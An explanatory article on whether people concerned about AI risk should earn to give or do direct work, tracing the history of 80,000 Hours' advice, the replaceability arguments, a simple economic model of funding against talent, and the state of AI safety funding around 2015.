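# Earning to give versus direct work in AI risk careers

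## What is earning to give, and why was it once the best-known advice?

Earning to give means taking a higher-paid job than one otherwise would in order to donate a large part of the income, typically 20 to 50 percent. Direct work means taking a job whose output is meant to reduce a problem. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do either, whether their concern is systems that act against their developers' intentions or people who misuse them. A researcher who tests whether AI models deceive their supervisors does direct work. A programmer at a trading firm who gives 40 percent of her salary to the nonprofit where that researcher works is earning to give.

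Companies that build AI models, universities, government institutes and independent nonprofits all hire people to work on AI risk. Companies and governments pay their own staff, so donations matter mainly to the nonprofits and to some academics. The largest philanthropic funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Anyone who donates from a salary is therefore giving alongside a funder with billions of dollars, and the value of their donation depends a good deal on what that funder doesn't fund.

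Most of the advice on this choice comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, and especially from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that has advised people on careers with social impact since 2011. Its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, which is relevant when weighing its claims about how badly the world needs more donors. Its guide *Earning to give* adds two conditions to the definition: the job should do no harm, and the money should go to effective organisations that are short of funding. The guide lists AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, among the fields that many people see no easy way into, though an accountant who isn't suited to alignment research can still help fund it.

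AI was close to invisible in the original case, though. The early examples were aid workers, bankers and malaria nets.

### The original argument

An essay on Brian Tomasik's website, *Reducing Suffering*, was one of the first web pages to make the case for earning to give. In it, he describes belonging to a secondary school club in the early 2000s that sold pizza to raise money against hunger. A sale took at least five to seven hours of the members' time and brought in about $150. A friend's father earned roughly that in an hour and a half, and Tomasik wondered why nobody asked him for it. Tomasik followed his own advice by working on Microsoft's search engine for four years. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2013) made the academic case for earning to give in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*.

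MacAskill's example is Sophie, a graduate with two offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country at an average of $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job at an average of $150,000, live on $50,000 and donate the rest. MacAskill first argues that her $100,000 a year in donations would pay for two charity workers, one to replace her and one more. He also argues that money moves between causes more easily than people do. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries produce 60 times the benefit of the median one for the same resources. As a donor, Sophie can fund the best programmes even if none of them offers her a job. She can also switch when the evidence changes, as it surely will over a thirty-year career.

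The last step is replaceability. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turns hers down, someone nearly as good will take it. If she would save ten lives a week in the job and her replacement would save nine, then her taking it saves one extra life a week. Someone would replace her in the lucrative job too, but that person would probably give away very little, so nearly all of her donations are extra.

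MacAskill multiplies these considerations together. He guesses that a typical graduate could fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times more cost-effective than the one where she would have worked, and that half the benefit of her own charity job would have happened without her:

(2 workers × 10) ÷ 0.5 = 40

So the donor makes forty times the difference. The inputs are guesses, though MacAskill calls them conservative, and most of the forty comes from the factor of ten, which assumes that Sophie would work at an ordinary charity but donate to an outstanding one. For somebody choosing between working at an AI safety nonprofit and donating to the same nonprofit, that factor is one, and the advantage drops to four. If nobody else would have done the job, the advantage drops to two, and even that assumes that each person the donation pays for is as good at the work as the donor would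 have been.

Tomasik was warier about several of these steps. He points out that if every employer in a field ranks applicants the same way and budgets are fixed, a new entrant displaces the weakest person who would otherwise have been hired, and the gap between the two may be large. The runner-up for her post simply finds work elsewhere in the field. He also notes that workers hired with a donor's money may be drawn away from other useful work. In his example, a donation lets one charity hire Bob, who does 1.3 units of good there but would have done 1.0 at another charity. That second charity then hires Chris, who does 0.6 and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The donation's net effect is 1.3 + 0.6 − 1.0, or 0.9 units. The cost can be far higher if the person hired was a donor. An activist who takes a $25,000 salary and would otherwise have given $75,000 to the same cause costs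 that cause $100,000.

Jonah Sinick, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote an early reply that 80,000 Hours republished as *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option*. Sinick thought that donors had already funded most of the good work that is easy to staff, and that the remaining work needed people of rare skill and motivation. If one of them turned down such a job, the replacement would probably be much worse, leave another valuable job to take it, or not exist. Someone who can earn a top finance salary might well achieve more by working directly than the two or three average charity workers the salary could pay for. Sinick guessed that "if you don't fund it, somebody else will" is true more often than "if you don't do it, somebody else will". He had little data for this intuition, but it describes a young research field like AI safety better than the example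 of Sophie's charity does. Tomasik had allowed for the same thing in what he called startup and fringe causes, where there may be nobody to hire.

His rule of thumb was that people should earn to give if there are many good projects and too little money, and do direct work if there is plenty of money and too few good projects. If the two are roughly in balance, they should do whichever they are better at compared with other altruists. Nearly every later shift in the advice has come from an argument about which of these conditions holds.

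### Jeff Kaufman's salary

80,000 Hours' standard example of earning to give is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston who, with his wife Julia Wise, has pledged to donate 30 percent of the family's income and has typically aimed for 50. A table in the guide compares his job at Google with that of a nonprofit chief executive. Kaufman earns $250,000 and donates half, which leaves him $125,000, while the chief executive earns $65,000 and donates nothing. In the table, Kaufman's job has a neutral direct effect on the world, and the chief executive's has a "very positive" one.

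According to 80,000 Hours, Kaufman could pay the salaries of "several" chief executives, but at $65,000 each, his donation would cover 1.9. Payroll taxes, which Tomasik reminds his readers to count, bring that below 1.8, even before office rent. The $65,000 comes from a 2012 pay survey that put the median for nonprofit heads between $50,000 and $75,000. At small organisations the median was $30,000 to $50,000, so Kaufman might have funded three or four of those heads. Nearly half of the large organisations paid more than $150,000, which exceeds his whole donation. The $125,000 that he keeps is before income tax.

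The figures show that a well-paid engineer can, without being rich, give away more than a typical nonprofit leader earns. Kaufman told a Boston radio station in December 2022 that the couple had donated about $2 million over 13 years, half of it to charities that GiveWell recommended. At roughly $5,000 a life, he estimated that this half had saved about 200 lives. The figures don't settle whether he did more good at Google. 80,000 Hours itself says there may have been no good chief executives in his areas of interest who lacked funding. The comparison also doesn't account for how well Kaufman himself would have run a nonprofit, and "very positive" can't be compared numerically with $125,000.

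By then he had stopped. In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022), Kaufman explained that he had gone back to Google in 2017 to donate because he had found no other job that suited him, though he already suspected he could do more good elsewhere. In March 2022 he noted that he was again thinking about doing something else because effective altruism now had so much more money. He left on 10 June and started three days later at a project that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. The couple still donate a significant share of their income, though a much smaller sum, and expect most of their impact to come from their work. His new job is direct work on pandemics rather than AI, but his decision to move when the supply of money changed follows Tomasik's rule.

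### How the idea spread

The promotion started with a talk in Oxford in February 2011. MacAskill took the first half and argued that earning to give could beat working at a nonprofit. His former student Benjamin Todd took the second and proposed that research, government policy and advocacy could be better still. In an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June 2022, Todd recalled that no one remembered his half. The audience numbered perhaps 25, of whom about six changed their careers, and several of the listeners joined MacAskill that summer in starting the group that became 80,000 Hours. (A helper took the name from the opening of a draft of MacAskill's paper, which then had 70,000 hours in a career. A professor of poetry preferred the sound of 80,000, and MacAskill changed the paper to match.)

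To attract attention, the founders made a poster asking Oxford's new students whether a doctor or a banker had more impact. They also borrowed a press strategy from Giving What We Can, a sister group whose members pledge a tenth of their income. That group had won wide coverage with the story of Oxford academics giving their money away. In November 2011, at the height of the Occupy protests, MacAskill published *Banking as an ethical career* (2011) on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre and defended it on the BBC's *Today* programme. He wrote that a banker could earn well over £6 million, give half and pay for several charity workers, and that each member of 80,000 Hours could expect to save over 10,000 lives.

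That last figure is about five times too high. Half of £6 million was about $4.5 million at the time. GiveWell then estimated that its top-ranked charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, saved a child's life for about $2,300, so the banker would save about 2,000 people. That is still an extraordinary thing to do with a career, but most members were never going to earn £6 million.

80,000 Hours called the idea "professional philanthropy" until August 2012, when Kaufman complained that the phrase was confusing and Tomasik suggested "earning to give". MacAskill used the new name in February 2013 in an article for the business site Quartz, *To save the world, don’t get a job at a charity*, which advised readers to work on Wall Street instead. The article called the charitable sector "people-rich but money-poor", an empirical assumption on which the whole argument depended. American public radio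 covered the story within weeks.

The largest burst of publicity came on 31 May 2013, when The Washington Post published Dylan Matthews's *Join Wall Street. Save the world.*, which profiled several donors. The central figure was Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer science graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm, lived with three roommates and gave away half his pay. Matthews also reported that MacAskill and his colleagues did not think earning to give was best for most people. The *New York Times* and the *National Review* published responses, and 80,000 Hours, in its reply to the coverage, reported more than 10,000 visitors to its website in two weeks.

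### The moral objections

The first reader to comment on MacAskill's 2011 post posed as a professional hit man and asked to join. He said he earned ten times what a banker did, someone else would do the killing if he stopped, and he could fund the best causes.

MacAskill answered with the doctrine of double effect, which says that one may cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good, but may not use harm as the means. A hit man gets his money by killing, while a banker whose trading hurts people does not need to hurt them to be paid. The commenter replied that drunk drivers do not intend harm either, and MacAskill answered that drunk drivers are not pursuing any greater good.

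In the academic paper, MacAskill argued for what he called the Strong Claim, that it is often better to give from a well-paid but morally controversial job than from an innocuous one that pays less. His examples were an engineer at a petrochemical company and a trader whose speculation makes wheat prices swing. If the engineer's replacement would emit as much carbon dioxide as she does, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and her donations help people. He excluded "reprehensible" work such as drug dealing. To support his claim, he cited Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

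Schindler is a poor guide to ordinary careers. He could see the people he was saving, and he deliberately ran his factories badly, which an employee who wants a bonus cannot do for long. A later critic on the Uehiro Centre blog argued that a donor feels wholly responsible for the good she does but shares responsibility for the harm with everyone else in her industry, so she gives the harm too little weight. The critic quoted a Wall Street veteran who said that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate more than they had ever made to undo the damage.

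80,000 Hours has since dropped the Strong Claim in practice. Its guide now advises against harmful careers even where the donations seem to outweigh the harm, citing Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example. The objection is especially relevant to people focused on AI, since Tomasik listed companies that speed up AI among the employers whose harm might cancel much of the benefit of a donor's giving.

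The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks worried that donors whose daily conduct is far from their deepest commitment would drift towards the conduct: "You will become more hedge fund, less malaria." 80,000 Hours replied that psychological research supports him to some degree, because people do take on the behaviour of their social group. It recommended that donors choose their colleagues carefully, spend free time with other donors and announce their intentions publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing. MacAskill had also suggested a legally binding deed. Tomasik's solution was a donor-advised fund, an account whose money already belongs to charity, so the donor can no longer spend it on herself.

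It is harder to say how often donors drift. In an article that Philanthropy Daily quoted, MacAskill reported that Trigg, at 27, had left the hedge fund for a programming job at a Chinese banking company and was still giving half. 80,000 Hours says that over ten years it has seen many people keep to their plans. Neither statement includes a count of those who did not, and people who quietly stop donating have little reason to report it.

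Some critics thought the problem was the economic system itself. Commenters on the 2011 post argued that finance takes its profits from the rest of society and draws away physicists who might have worked on fusion. John Humphrys asked on BBC radio whether, by this logic, everyone should become a banker. 80,000 Hours' *Today Show* answered that the advice was for individuals at the margin, and was unlikely to cause a shortage of aid workers because the sector had far more applicants than jobs. Supporters of earning to give also replied that donations can fund campaigns to change the system as well as bed nets, and often cited Friedrich Engels, who worked in textile management to support Karl Marx. The present guide concedes more, saying that people who think the economic system is very bad, and whose choice of job would lead others to support it, should count that as a real harm and weigh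 it against their donations. A member of 80,000 Hours replied on the blog that anyone who could do huge good through fusion research should do it, and that the argument applied to typical physicists and typical charity workers. This was a bigger concession than it seemed in 2011, because the argument is weaker in fields that depend more on unusual people.

### Why it stuck

80,000 Hours insisted from early on that people had misread it. When it republished Sinick's essay, it said it had never claimed that earning to give was typically the best way to have an impact, only that it was better than a typical nonprofit job. That accurately describes MacAskill's paper. But at a conference in San Francisco in August 2014, the staff found that many effective altruists, who were supposed to know the organization best, still saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give.

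In a 2015 post for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill accepted a good part of the blame. The organisation had promoted earning to give heavily as a marketing strategy, had not pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it, and had not foreseen how much more memorable it would be than its other messages. He regretted this but denied any intent to mislead. He also acknowledged that the public was partly right, because staff used to think a large proportion of people should earn to give for the long term. By 2015, staff estimates of the proportion of altruistic graduates who should do so ranged from 10 to 20 percent.

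The replaceability step of the argument held up least well. In *Our mistakes*, its list of errors, 80,000 Hours says that its early treatment of replaceability was too simple, and admits that some of its content suggested that readers should avoid direct jobs or could accept harmful ones. Staff feared that they had led people to turn down jobs they should have taken at high-impact organisations. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours wrote that anyone who fits a job well is probably not easy to replace, and that readers who wanted to be certain could ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

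## How can a year of donations be compared with a year of work?

An employer can tell an applicant whether it would fill the job without her. To choose between taking the job and earning to give, she also has to measure a year of her work and a year of her donations in the same unit, usually dollars.

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (80,000 Hours, November 2015), Benjamin Todd defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. This definition compares marginal returns, meaning what the next worker and the next dollar would each add to the people and money already there. For example, a field with hundreds of chemists and no laboratory needs chemists, but one more would add very little.

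Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, illustrates talent and funding constraints with two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. The talent-constrained one has $5 million a year but has spent a year failing to find anybody suitable. The funding-constrained one has less than $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and can't afford to hire the good people who have written in asking for work. Most real organisations fall somewhere in between.

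Even in a talent-constrained field, a particular person may contribute more by earning to give. If a researcher costs $60,000 a year and achieves as much as $120,000 in cash would, the field meets Todd's definition, but someone who could donate $150,000 a year would still help it more by donating. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018) offers a definition closer to the career choice, calling an organisation talent-constrained when people who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. Todd admits in a footnote that, oddly, this definition would count an organisation looking for a community organiser as more constrained than one looking for a chief operating officer, merely because community organisers earn less elsewhere and so could donate less.

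### A simple model

Suppose that a field turns money and people into useful work according to this formula:

Y = F^a × L^(1−a)

Y is the field's output, F is its money per year, and L is the number of suitable people. The exponent a is between 0 and 1 and is larger in fields where output depends more on money. If a is 0.5, increasing either money or people by 1 percent raises output by about half a percent.

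One more dollar adds a × Y/F to output, and one more person adds (1 − a) × Y/L. Dividing the person's contribution by the dollar's gives the value of a person in dollars:

Value of one more person = ((1 − a)/a) × F/L

F/L is the money available per person. If the money doubles while the number of people stays the same, the value of one more person doubles.

Todd has described effective altruism in much the same way, but without an explicit formula. In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk from October 2021, he treated impact as increasing with people and funding at a diminishing rate, and noted that each probably makes the other more useful. To add people and money together, he counted each person as $100,000 a year, and he called the resulting totals made up.

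His 2015 article also restates the definition of talent constraint for economists, in terms of elasticities. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. The restatement is not quite equivalent to the original definition, which compares one worker with one salary. In the formula above, the elasticities stay at a and 1 − a however much money arrives, so extra money could never make a field more talent-constrained under the restated definition, though it can under the original.

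### The $150,000 example

If a field has $10 million a year and 100 suitable people, and a is 0.5, one more person is worth $100,000 a year. A software engineer who could donate $150,000 a year has an offer from one of the field's nonprofits. If she declines, the nonprofit will hire the runner-up, who is about as good as anyone else in the field. The engineer is twice as good, so by accepting she would add the equivalent of one extra person.

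The nonprofit's indifference value for her, the donation it would accept in her place, is therefore $100,000 a year. Her $150,000 donation is worth more than her work, so she should earn to give. The donation would add 1.5 percent to the field's money and about 0.75 percent to its output, while her work would add 1 percent to its workforce and about 0.5 percent to its output.

Suppose a new donor then doubles the field's money to $20 million. The candidate's donation would now raise output by less than 0.4 percent, while her work would still raise it by 0.5 percent. Her indifference value rises to $200,000, and she should take the job. The better option changes when the field has $15 million. If the new donor withdraws, the candidate's indifference value returns to $100,000 and she should earn to give, even though her skills, pay and generosity have not changed.

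| What has happened | Money | Suitable people | Her indifference value | Her donation | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 million | 100 | $100,000 | $150,000 | Earning to give |
| Money doubles | $20 million | 100 | $200,000 | $150,000 | Direct work |
| People then double too | $20 million | 200 | $100,000 | $150,000 | Earning to give |
| The new money vanishes | $10 million | 200 | $50,000 | $150,000 | Earning to give |

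Growth in funding favours direct work only while it outpaces growth in the number of suitable people. As the last row shows, if a boom attracts another hundred people and then ends, an additional person is worth half as much as before the boom.

The dollar amounts depend on a, which nobody has measured. If a were 0.8, as might suit a charity that hands out bed nets, one more person in the original field would be worth $25,000. If it were 0.2, the figure would be $400,000. The formula is therefore much better for showing whether work becomes more or less valuable relative to donations than for estimating their current relative value.

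Even the doubling depends on how easily a field can use money in place of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the formula above. If it were 2, doubling the money would raise the engineer's indifference value only to about $141,000, and she should go on donating. If it were 0.5, her indifference value would rise to $400,000. AI systems that can do part of the staff's work would make money a closer substitute for people, so extra money would raise her indifference value less.

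In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, Sempere and Trammell (2021) model a movement that can spend its money on recruitment or direct work, or invest it. Under their assumptions about how hard recruitment gets, the number of members levels off over the very long run while the money keeps growing, and they tentatively conclude that earning to give should eventually be phased out. Trammell had argued in March 2020 that the ratio of money to people would fluctuate, so a donor could invest and wait for projects to be short of cash again, but the model changed his mind. One reader objected that members leave the movement in the model but money never does, although rich donors can leave too. Trammell replied that such losses would act like a lower return on investment, which makes it less certain that the long-run result applies.

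The engineer's $150,000 also depends partly on how much of her pay she chooses to keep. *Altruism and Occupational Choice* (Morduch and Szafarz, 2019) models a worker who cares about both her own spending and a nonprofit's output. She can work for the nonprofit at a reduced wage or work for a company and donate. If she couldn't spare any cash even on a company salary, she can give only her labour. If she has enough other income to donate in either job, the nonprofit ends up with more money when she takes the company job, but only by a share of the pay gap. That share is half if she weighs the nonprofit's budget as heavily as her own spending, so a job that pays $100,000 more brings the nonprofit an extra $50,000.

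In the two economists' model, however, a devoted worker helps the nonprofit only by costing it less, never by doing something a regular employee couldn't. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to jobs that many people could do, but a poor one to research posts. It also shows that people who enjoy the feeling of working for a good cause may take a job when the nonprofit would have preferred their money, a conflict that matters for both kinds of work.

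### Asking the employer

Since a is unknown, an applicant can't work out her indifference value from a field's accounts. Todd suggested asking the field's leaders how they would trade money against hires. 80,000 Hours asked four biomedical professors what yearly sum they would give up to gain an outstanding colleague. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. An applicant can ask an employer a narrower question: "How large a yearly donation would make you equally happy to hire your next choice instead of me?"

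A careful employer would estimate what a candidate would add in a year and subtract her salary, her managers' time and any other costs. It would then do the same for the runner-up and take the difference. Salary cancels out if both would be paid the same. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* gives an example with three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and who would each use $100,000 of a manager's time. Subtracting that time leaves $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. If the best candidate goes elsewhere, the employer loses $40,000, and her donation should be compared with that figure rather than with the fact that she is worth five times as much as the runner-up.

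Few employers make this comparison carefully. 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations about the value of their recent hires, and some gave figures in the millions. It believes that most of the leaders thought about their answers for a couple of minutes. They may have overrated people they had chosen themselves. Losing a colleague is also easier to picture than all the ways one would adapt to the loss or use the money.

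The survey asked about current employees, whose value includes the cost of replacing them. If a round of hiring takes a month of senior staff time and the employer values that time at $100,000, a current employee is worth $100,000 more than an equally good applicant. The figure is illustrative, but an error of that size would be enough to reverse the engineer's decision.

Other biases lower the answer. A charity that gives a high figure is telling a possible donor that donations don't achieve much. Employers may also forget that a junior hire could be managing a team in five years, or doing useful work somewhere else.

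An organisation that can easily raise money will put a high price on any worker because it has little use for more cash. That is a reason not to donate to it, but the engineer can give her $150,000 to a group that is short of money. 80,000 Hours drafted a better question to account for this. A genie offers the employer either a new applicant (rather than a current employee), as far ahead of the next best as its last hire seemed to be, or X dollars to share among any organisations it likes. The employer names the X at which it would value the two offers equally. But the question is convoluted, and 80,000 Hours worried that respondents would find it harder to answer by intuition.

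Even if the nonprofit answers perfectly, its figure may leave out the value of the runner-up's next job. Tomasik counted this as a benefit, and *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) does too. Suppose that job is worth $60,000 a year to the field. The engineer then adds $160,000 in total by taking the nonprofit's offer, slightly more than her donation. The nonprofit would still say $100,000, because it gets no benefit from the runner-up's next job. If too few organisations can take on staff and the runner-up finds nothing useful to do, $100,000 is the right figure.

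### Why not just pay more?

If a nonprofit would give up $200,000 a year to hire someone, it could presumably offer that person some of the money. Naik (2014), in *On the concept of talent constrained organizations*, asked why organisations that complain of a talent shortage don't offer higher pay. If higher pay attracted the people they needed, money and people would be nearly interchangeable. A person could then never be worth much more than the cost of hiring one, and a talent gap would only show that someone was unwilling to pay.

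Naik considered five possible explanations for why organisations that say they are short of talent don't raise salaries, and rejected some of them outright. He thought an organisation without the cash for higher salaries is short of money, even if it describes the problem differently. He also wasn't persuaded that the right people are too rare, because people who would come for a high salary don't apply to places known for low ones. If such people don't exist at all, he thought, the organisation's hope of finding them is wishful thinking. The other three explanations were that the best people ought to be willing to work for little, that large pay gaps upset colleagues, and that funders are irrational about high salaries. For example, a charity that paid its chief executive $300,000 might lose donors who found the figure repellent.

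People who had done the hiring replied in the comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, ranked the effect on colleagues first, irrationality second and real scarcity third. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's chief executive at the time, agreed with the order and said he had been irrational himself. He had repeatedly resisted higher salaries, and he now thought his board had twice been right to be less timid about them. Their replies support part of Naik's objection.

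Raising pay to attract one person is expensive if colleagues get the raise too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that has to raise salaries by 10 percent to attract an eleventh. If everyone earns $100,000 and the raise goes to all of them, hiring the eleventh person increases the wage bill from $1 million to $1.21 million, so she costs $210,000. If her work is worth $200,000 a year, the organisation would gain by hiring her at the old salary but is right not to raise pay to get her. It can therefore truthfully report a talent gap while offering half of what the work is worth. Money could fill the gap, but it would take about twice the advertised salary.

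Training is another obstacle. Todd argued in 2015 that AI safety research took many years to learn and interested few people, so higher salaries wouldn't help much. Donations can fund courses and fellowships, but these take time to produce researchers. Koehler and colleagues write that differences between types of resources matter more when there is less time to convert one into another. Todd also thought higher pay attracts somewhat better people, but not hugely better ones, because those who care most about doing good tend to care less about money.

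Donations can increase the number of suitable people, but only after a delay. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the field grew by 3,000 percent over eight years, which works out at over 50 percent a year, and had more than a thousand people by 2025. Much of that growth came from deliberate recruitment and training, which cost money. It is reasonable to treat the number of suitable people as nearly fixed for a decision about next year, but not for one about a whole career.

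The most interesting reply to Naik is that this kind of research is hard for a funder to monitor. In a footnote to the 2015 article, Todd imagines paying ordinary computer scientists, who aren't worried about existential risks, to research the dangers of AI. The funder can't easily tell from day to day whether they are making progress, because the questions are vague and open to dispute. The researchers may struggle even to guess which lines of work the funder would find most important. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person pays another to act for them but can't check the work and doesn't share the other's aims.

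On this view, money works well as long as the funder can find people who share its aims. Once those people all have jobs, the funder must either give up on work that is hard to check or pay far more to align everyone's incentives. Malaria nets are different because a donor can count them, so money remains the main bottleneck there. Morduch and Szafarz cite earlier economic research to support the general point that workers who believe in an organisation's mission reduce its monitoring problems.

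In the discussion of Naik's post, somebody asked whether MIRI could hire the mathematician Terence Tao for $10 million a year. A commenter replied that a researcher without a real interest in the problem would drift towards whatever helped their career. That commenter didn't know of any star mathematician who wanted to work on the theory of safe AI but only for a high salary, and would have asked donors for the money if a good one had turned up. Another commenter worried that very high pay could attract impostors and worsen the applicant pool.

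But the monitoring argument can be taken too far. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that many effective altruists confuse willingness to work for low pay with fitness for the job. It quotes one leader who thought that higher salaries would hardly help because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic. In response, it cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who had found that some people need much more pay than others, for instance because of their career stage. Someone with a mortgage and two children may share all the funder's aims and still be unable to live on $60,000. A commenter on *Considerations on compensation* complained that the discussion had ignored people who would never donate but would do good work for pay.

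Each side's argument fits some jobs. When nobody can say what good research would look like, a funder has reason to insist on researchers who care about the answer. The case is weaker for an accountant, or for a software engineer with a clear specification, because a manager can see whether the work is done. In 2018, 80,000 Hours wanted even the operations staff of AI organisations to be interested in the long-term development of AI, and this requirement presumably caused some of the staff shortage. If a job is still vacant even though the work is easy to check, Naik's question is the right one to ask the employer.

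### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats suitable people as identical, and small changes to this assumption can matter more than large changes in funding. If the engineer were 20 percent better than the runner-up rather than twice as good, her indifference value would be $20,000 at the start and $40,000 after the money doubled, and she should donate in both cases. If she were four times as good, it would be $300,000 at the start, and she should take the job without waiting for the new donor. Differences this large are possible. 80,000 Hours mentions claims that researchers' output varies a hundredfold, though employers can predict only some of this variation when hiring. Learning how she compares with the runner-up would therefore help an applicant decide more than most news about funding would.

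The formula's L also combines different kinds of labour. In 2018, 80,000 Hours listed several kinds of people whom AI work needed, including machine learning researchers capable of field-defining work, managers who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff, and policy experts with the background for influential government posts. New money can make one of these groups far more valuable without raising the value of an able graduate who belongs to none of them. Todd had come to regret the phrase "talent constraint" because it suggested that any talented person could help and that anyone who failed to get a job wasn't talented. An organisation with enough money and good applicants can also be unable to grow because its managers have no time, a limit that the formula omits because it has only two inputs.

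F is also hard to estimate. Philanthropists fund only part of the work on AI risk, and Koehler and colleagues describe how a motivated person can find a salary elsewhere, such as in a government or university. When donors leave, a nonprofit researcher may lose her job while a civil servant working on the same problem keeps hers. The fall in the value of direct work in the last row of the table therefore applies mainly to jobs that depend on donations.

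The formula also covers a single year, while a career lasts for decades. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations what they lacked, they often described their needs over the next year or so, but somebody deciding what to train for needs to know what will be scarce over the next 5 to 20 years. In the example, the better option is worth $50,000 a year more than the other, whether the field has $10 million or $20 million. If the engineer had to make a permanent choice, she would have to guess which funding level would last longer.

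Earning to give is slightly less risky than direct work because, as MacAskill argued, donations are easier to redirect than people. A donor can also save her money for a year when funding is scarce, although waiting would make it less useful if the problem is as urgent as many people who work on AI risk think. But someone who has spent five years learning to do alignment research can't turn those years into expertise on pandemics if the funding disappears.

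## Why did 80,000 Hours turn towards direct work in 2015?

The early case for earning to give assumed that charities had plenty of people and too little money. 80,000 Hours believed by 2015 that the reverse was true of most causes its readers supported. MacAskill announced the change in July, mainly to correct the impression that the organisation existed to promote earning to give. In November, Todd went further and called the movement's preoccupation with money one of its more serious mistakes.

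MacAskill's post for 80,000 Hours reported a poll of four staff members, including himself. Each said what portion of "altruistically motivated graduates from a good university" who would consider any career should make earning to give their long-term aim, "at this point in time, and on the margin". MacAskill and Roman Duda answered 15 percent, Todd 20 and Rob Wiblin 10.

MacAskill called the 15 percent figure the result of a straw poll, not a definitive answer. It applied only to people open to any career, a narrow group because most people have tastes, debts or families that rule some careers out. "On the margin" refers to the next few graduates, given what everyone else was already doing, so 15 percent was not a target for the whole movement. "Long term" excludes people who take a well-paid job for a few years to learn something. MacAskill still recommended consulting to graduates with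 no clear plan, and he thought that outside effective altruism far too few people considered earning to give.

He had several reasons for the low figure. Organisations in the movement generally reported more trouble finding staff than money. Some people who earned to give could already pay several salaries each. Good Ventures meant to spend most of its billions within 30 to 40 years, and people would have to find good uses for that money. Even obscure ideas were attracting funders. GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to very poor people, had grown to $7 million a year, and research on the responsible development of AI had attracted Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as funders within a couple of years.

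His most interesting reason is that many people want to do good only in a career they would enjoy anyway, and for some of them that career pays well. They will donate regardless of what 80,000 Hours advises, so a graduate who is willing to do anything should look for work that these people won't do.

MacAskill also gave what he called a boring mathematical reason, that far more careers fall outside earning to give than within it. This argument fails because the number of kinds of job doesn't determine how many people should do each. An orchestra, for example, has many instruments besides the violin but needs more violinists than any other kind of player.

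### The case from AI safety

In an essay for 80,000 Hours, Todd judged most of the movement's causes, including AI safety, to be more constrained by talent than by funding. Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had won large academic grants and might not be able to fill the posts these funded. Todd also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety researchers but didn't see enough good ones. Other funders doubted that the research could make progress at all, and he thought the priority in their case was for someone to show that it could.

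These sums were small for philanthropy but very large for the field. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), organisations working explicitly on the problem spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Musk's gift alone was more than five times that. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Part of the increase went on higher pay, because several researchers left nonprofits and universities for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where AI Impacts roughly estimated that each cost $300,000 a year.

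The grant round Musk funded is the best test of Todd's claim, because Open Philanthropy published an account of it. The institute received nearly 300 applications and had $6 million to award. After its staff and advisers read the first-round proposals, Open Philanthropy concluded that the institute would have to reject a number of promising ones, so it added $1,186,000. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million over three years.

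AI safety was therefore funding-constrained for a few months, until one foundation noticed the gap and filled it. That single decision provided as much money as two dozen software engineers could have given at $50,000 each.

Money may have been tighter than one would guess from the number of winners. The institute told finalists that bids below $100,000 had better odds. Some applicants thought about withdrawing, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were one reason applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. When it reviewed the projects a year and a half after they began, Open Philanthropy was surprised to find many running on around $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost.

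Other details of the round support Todd. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from the institute's poll of reviewers. In the later review, its programme officer Daniel Dewey picked out four of the 37 projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, though he had little confidence in these judgments. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried about the monitoring problem Todd described, in which researchers put a safety label on work they would have done anyway.

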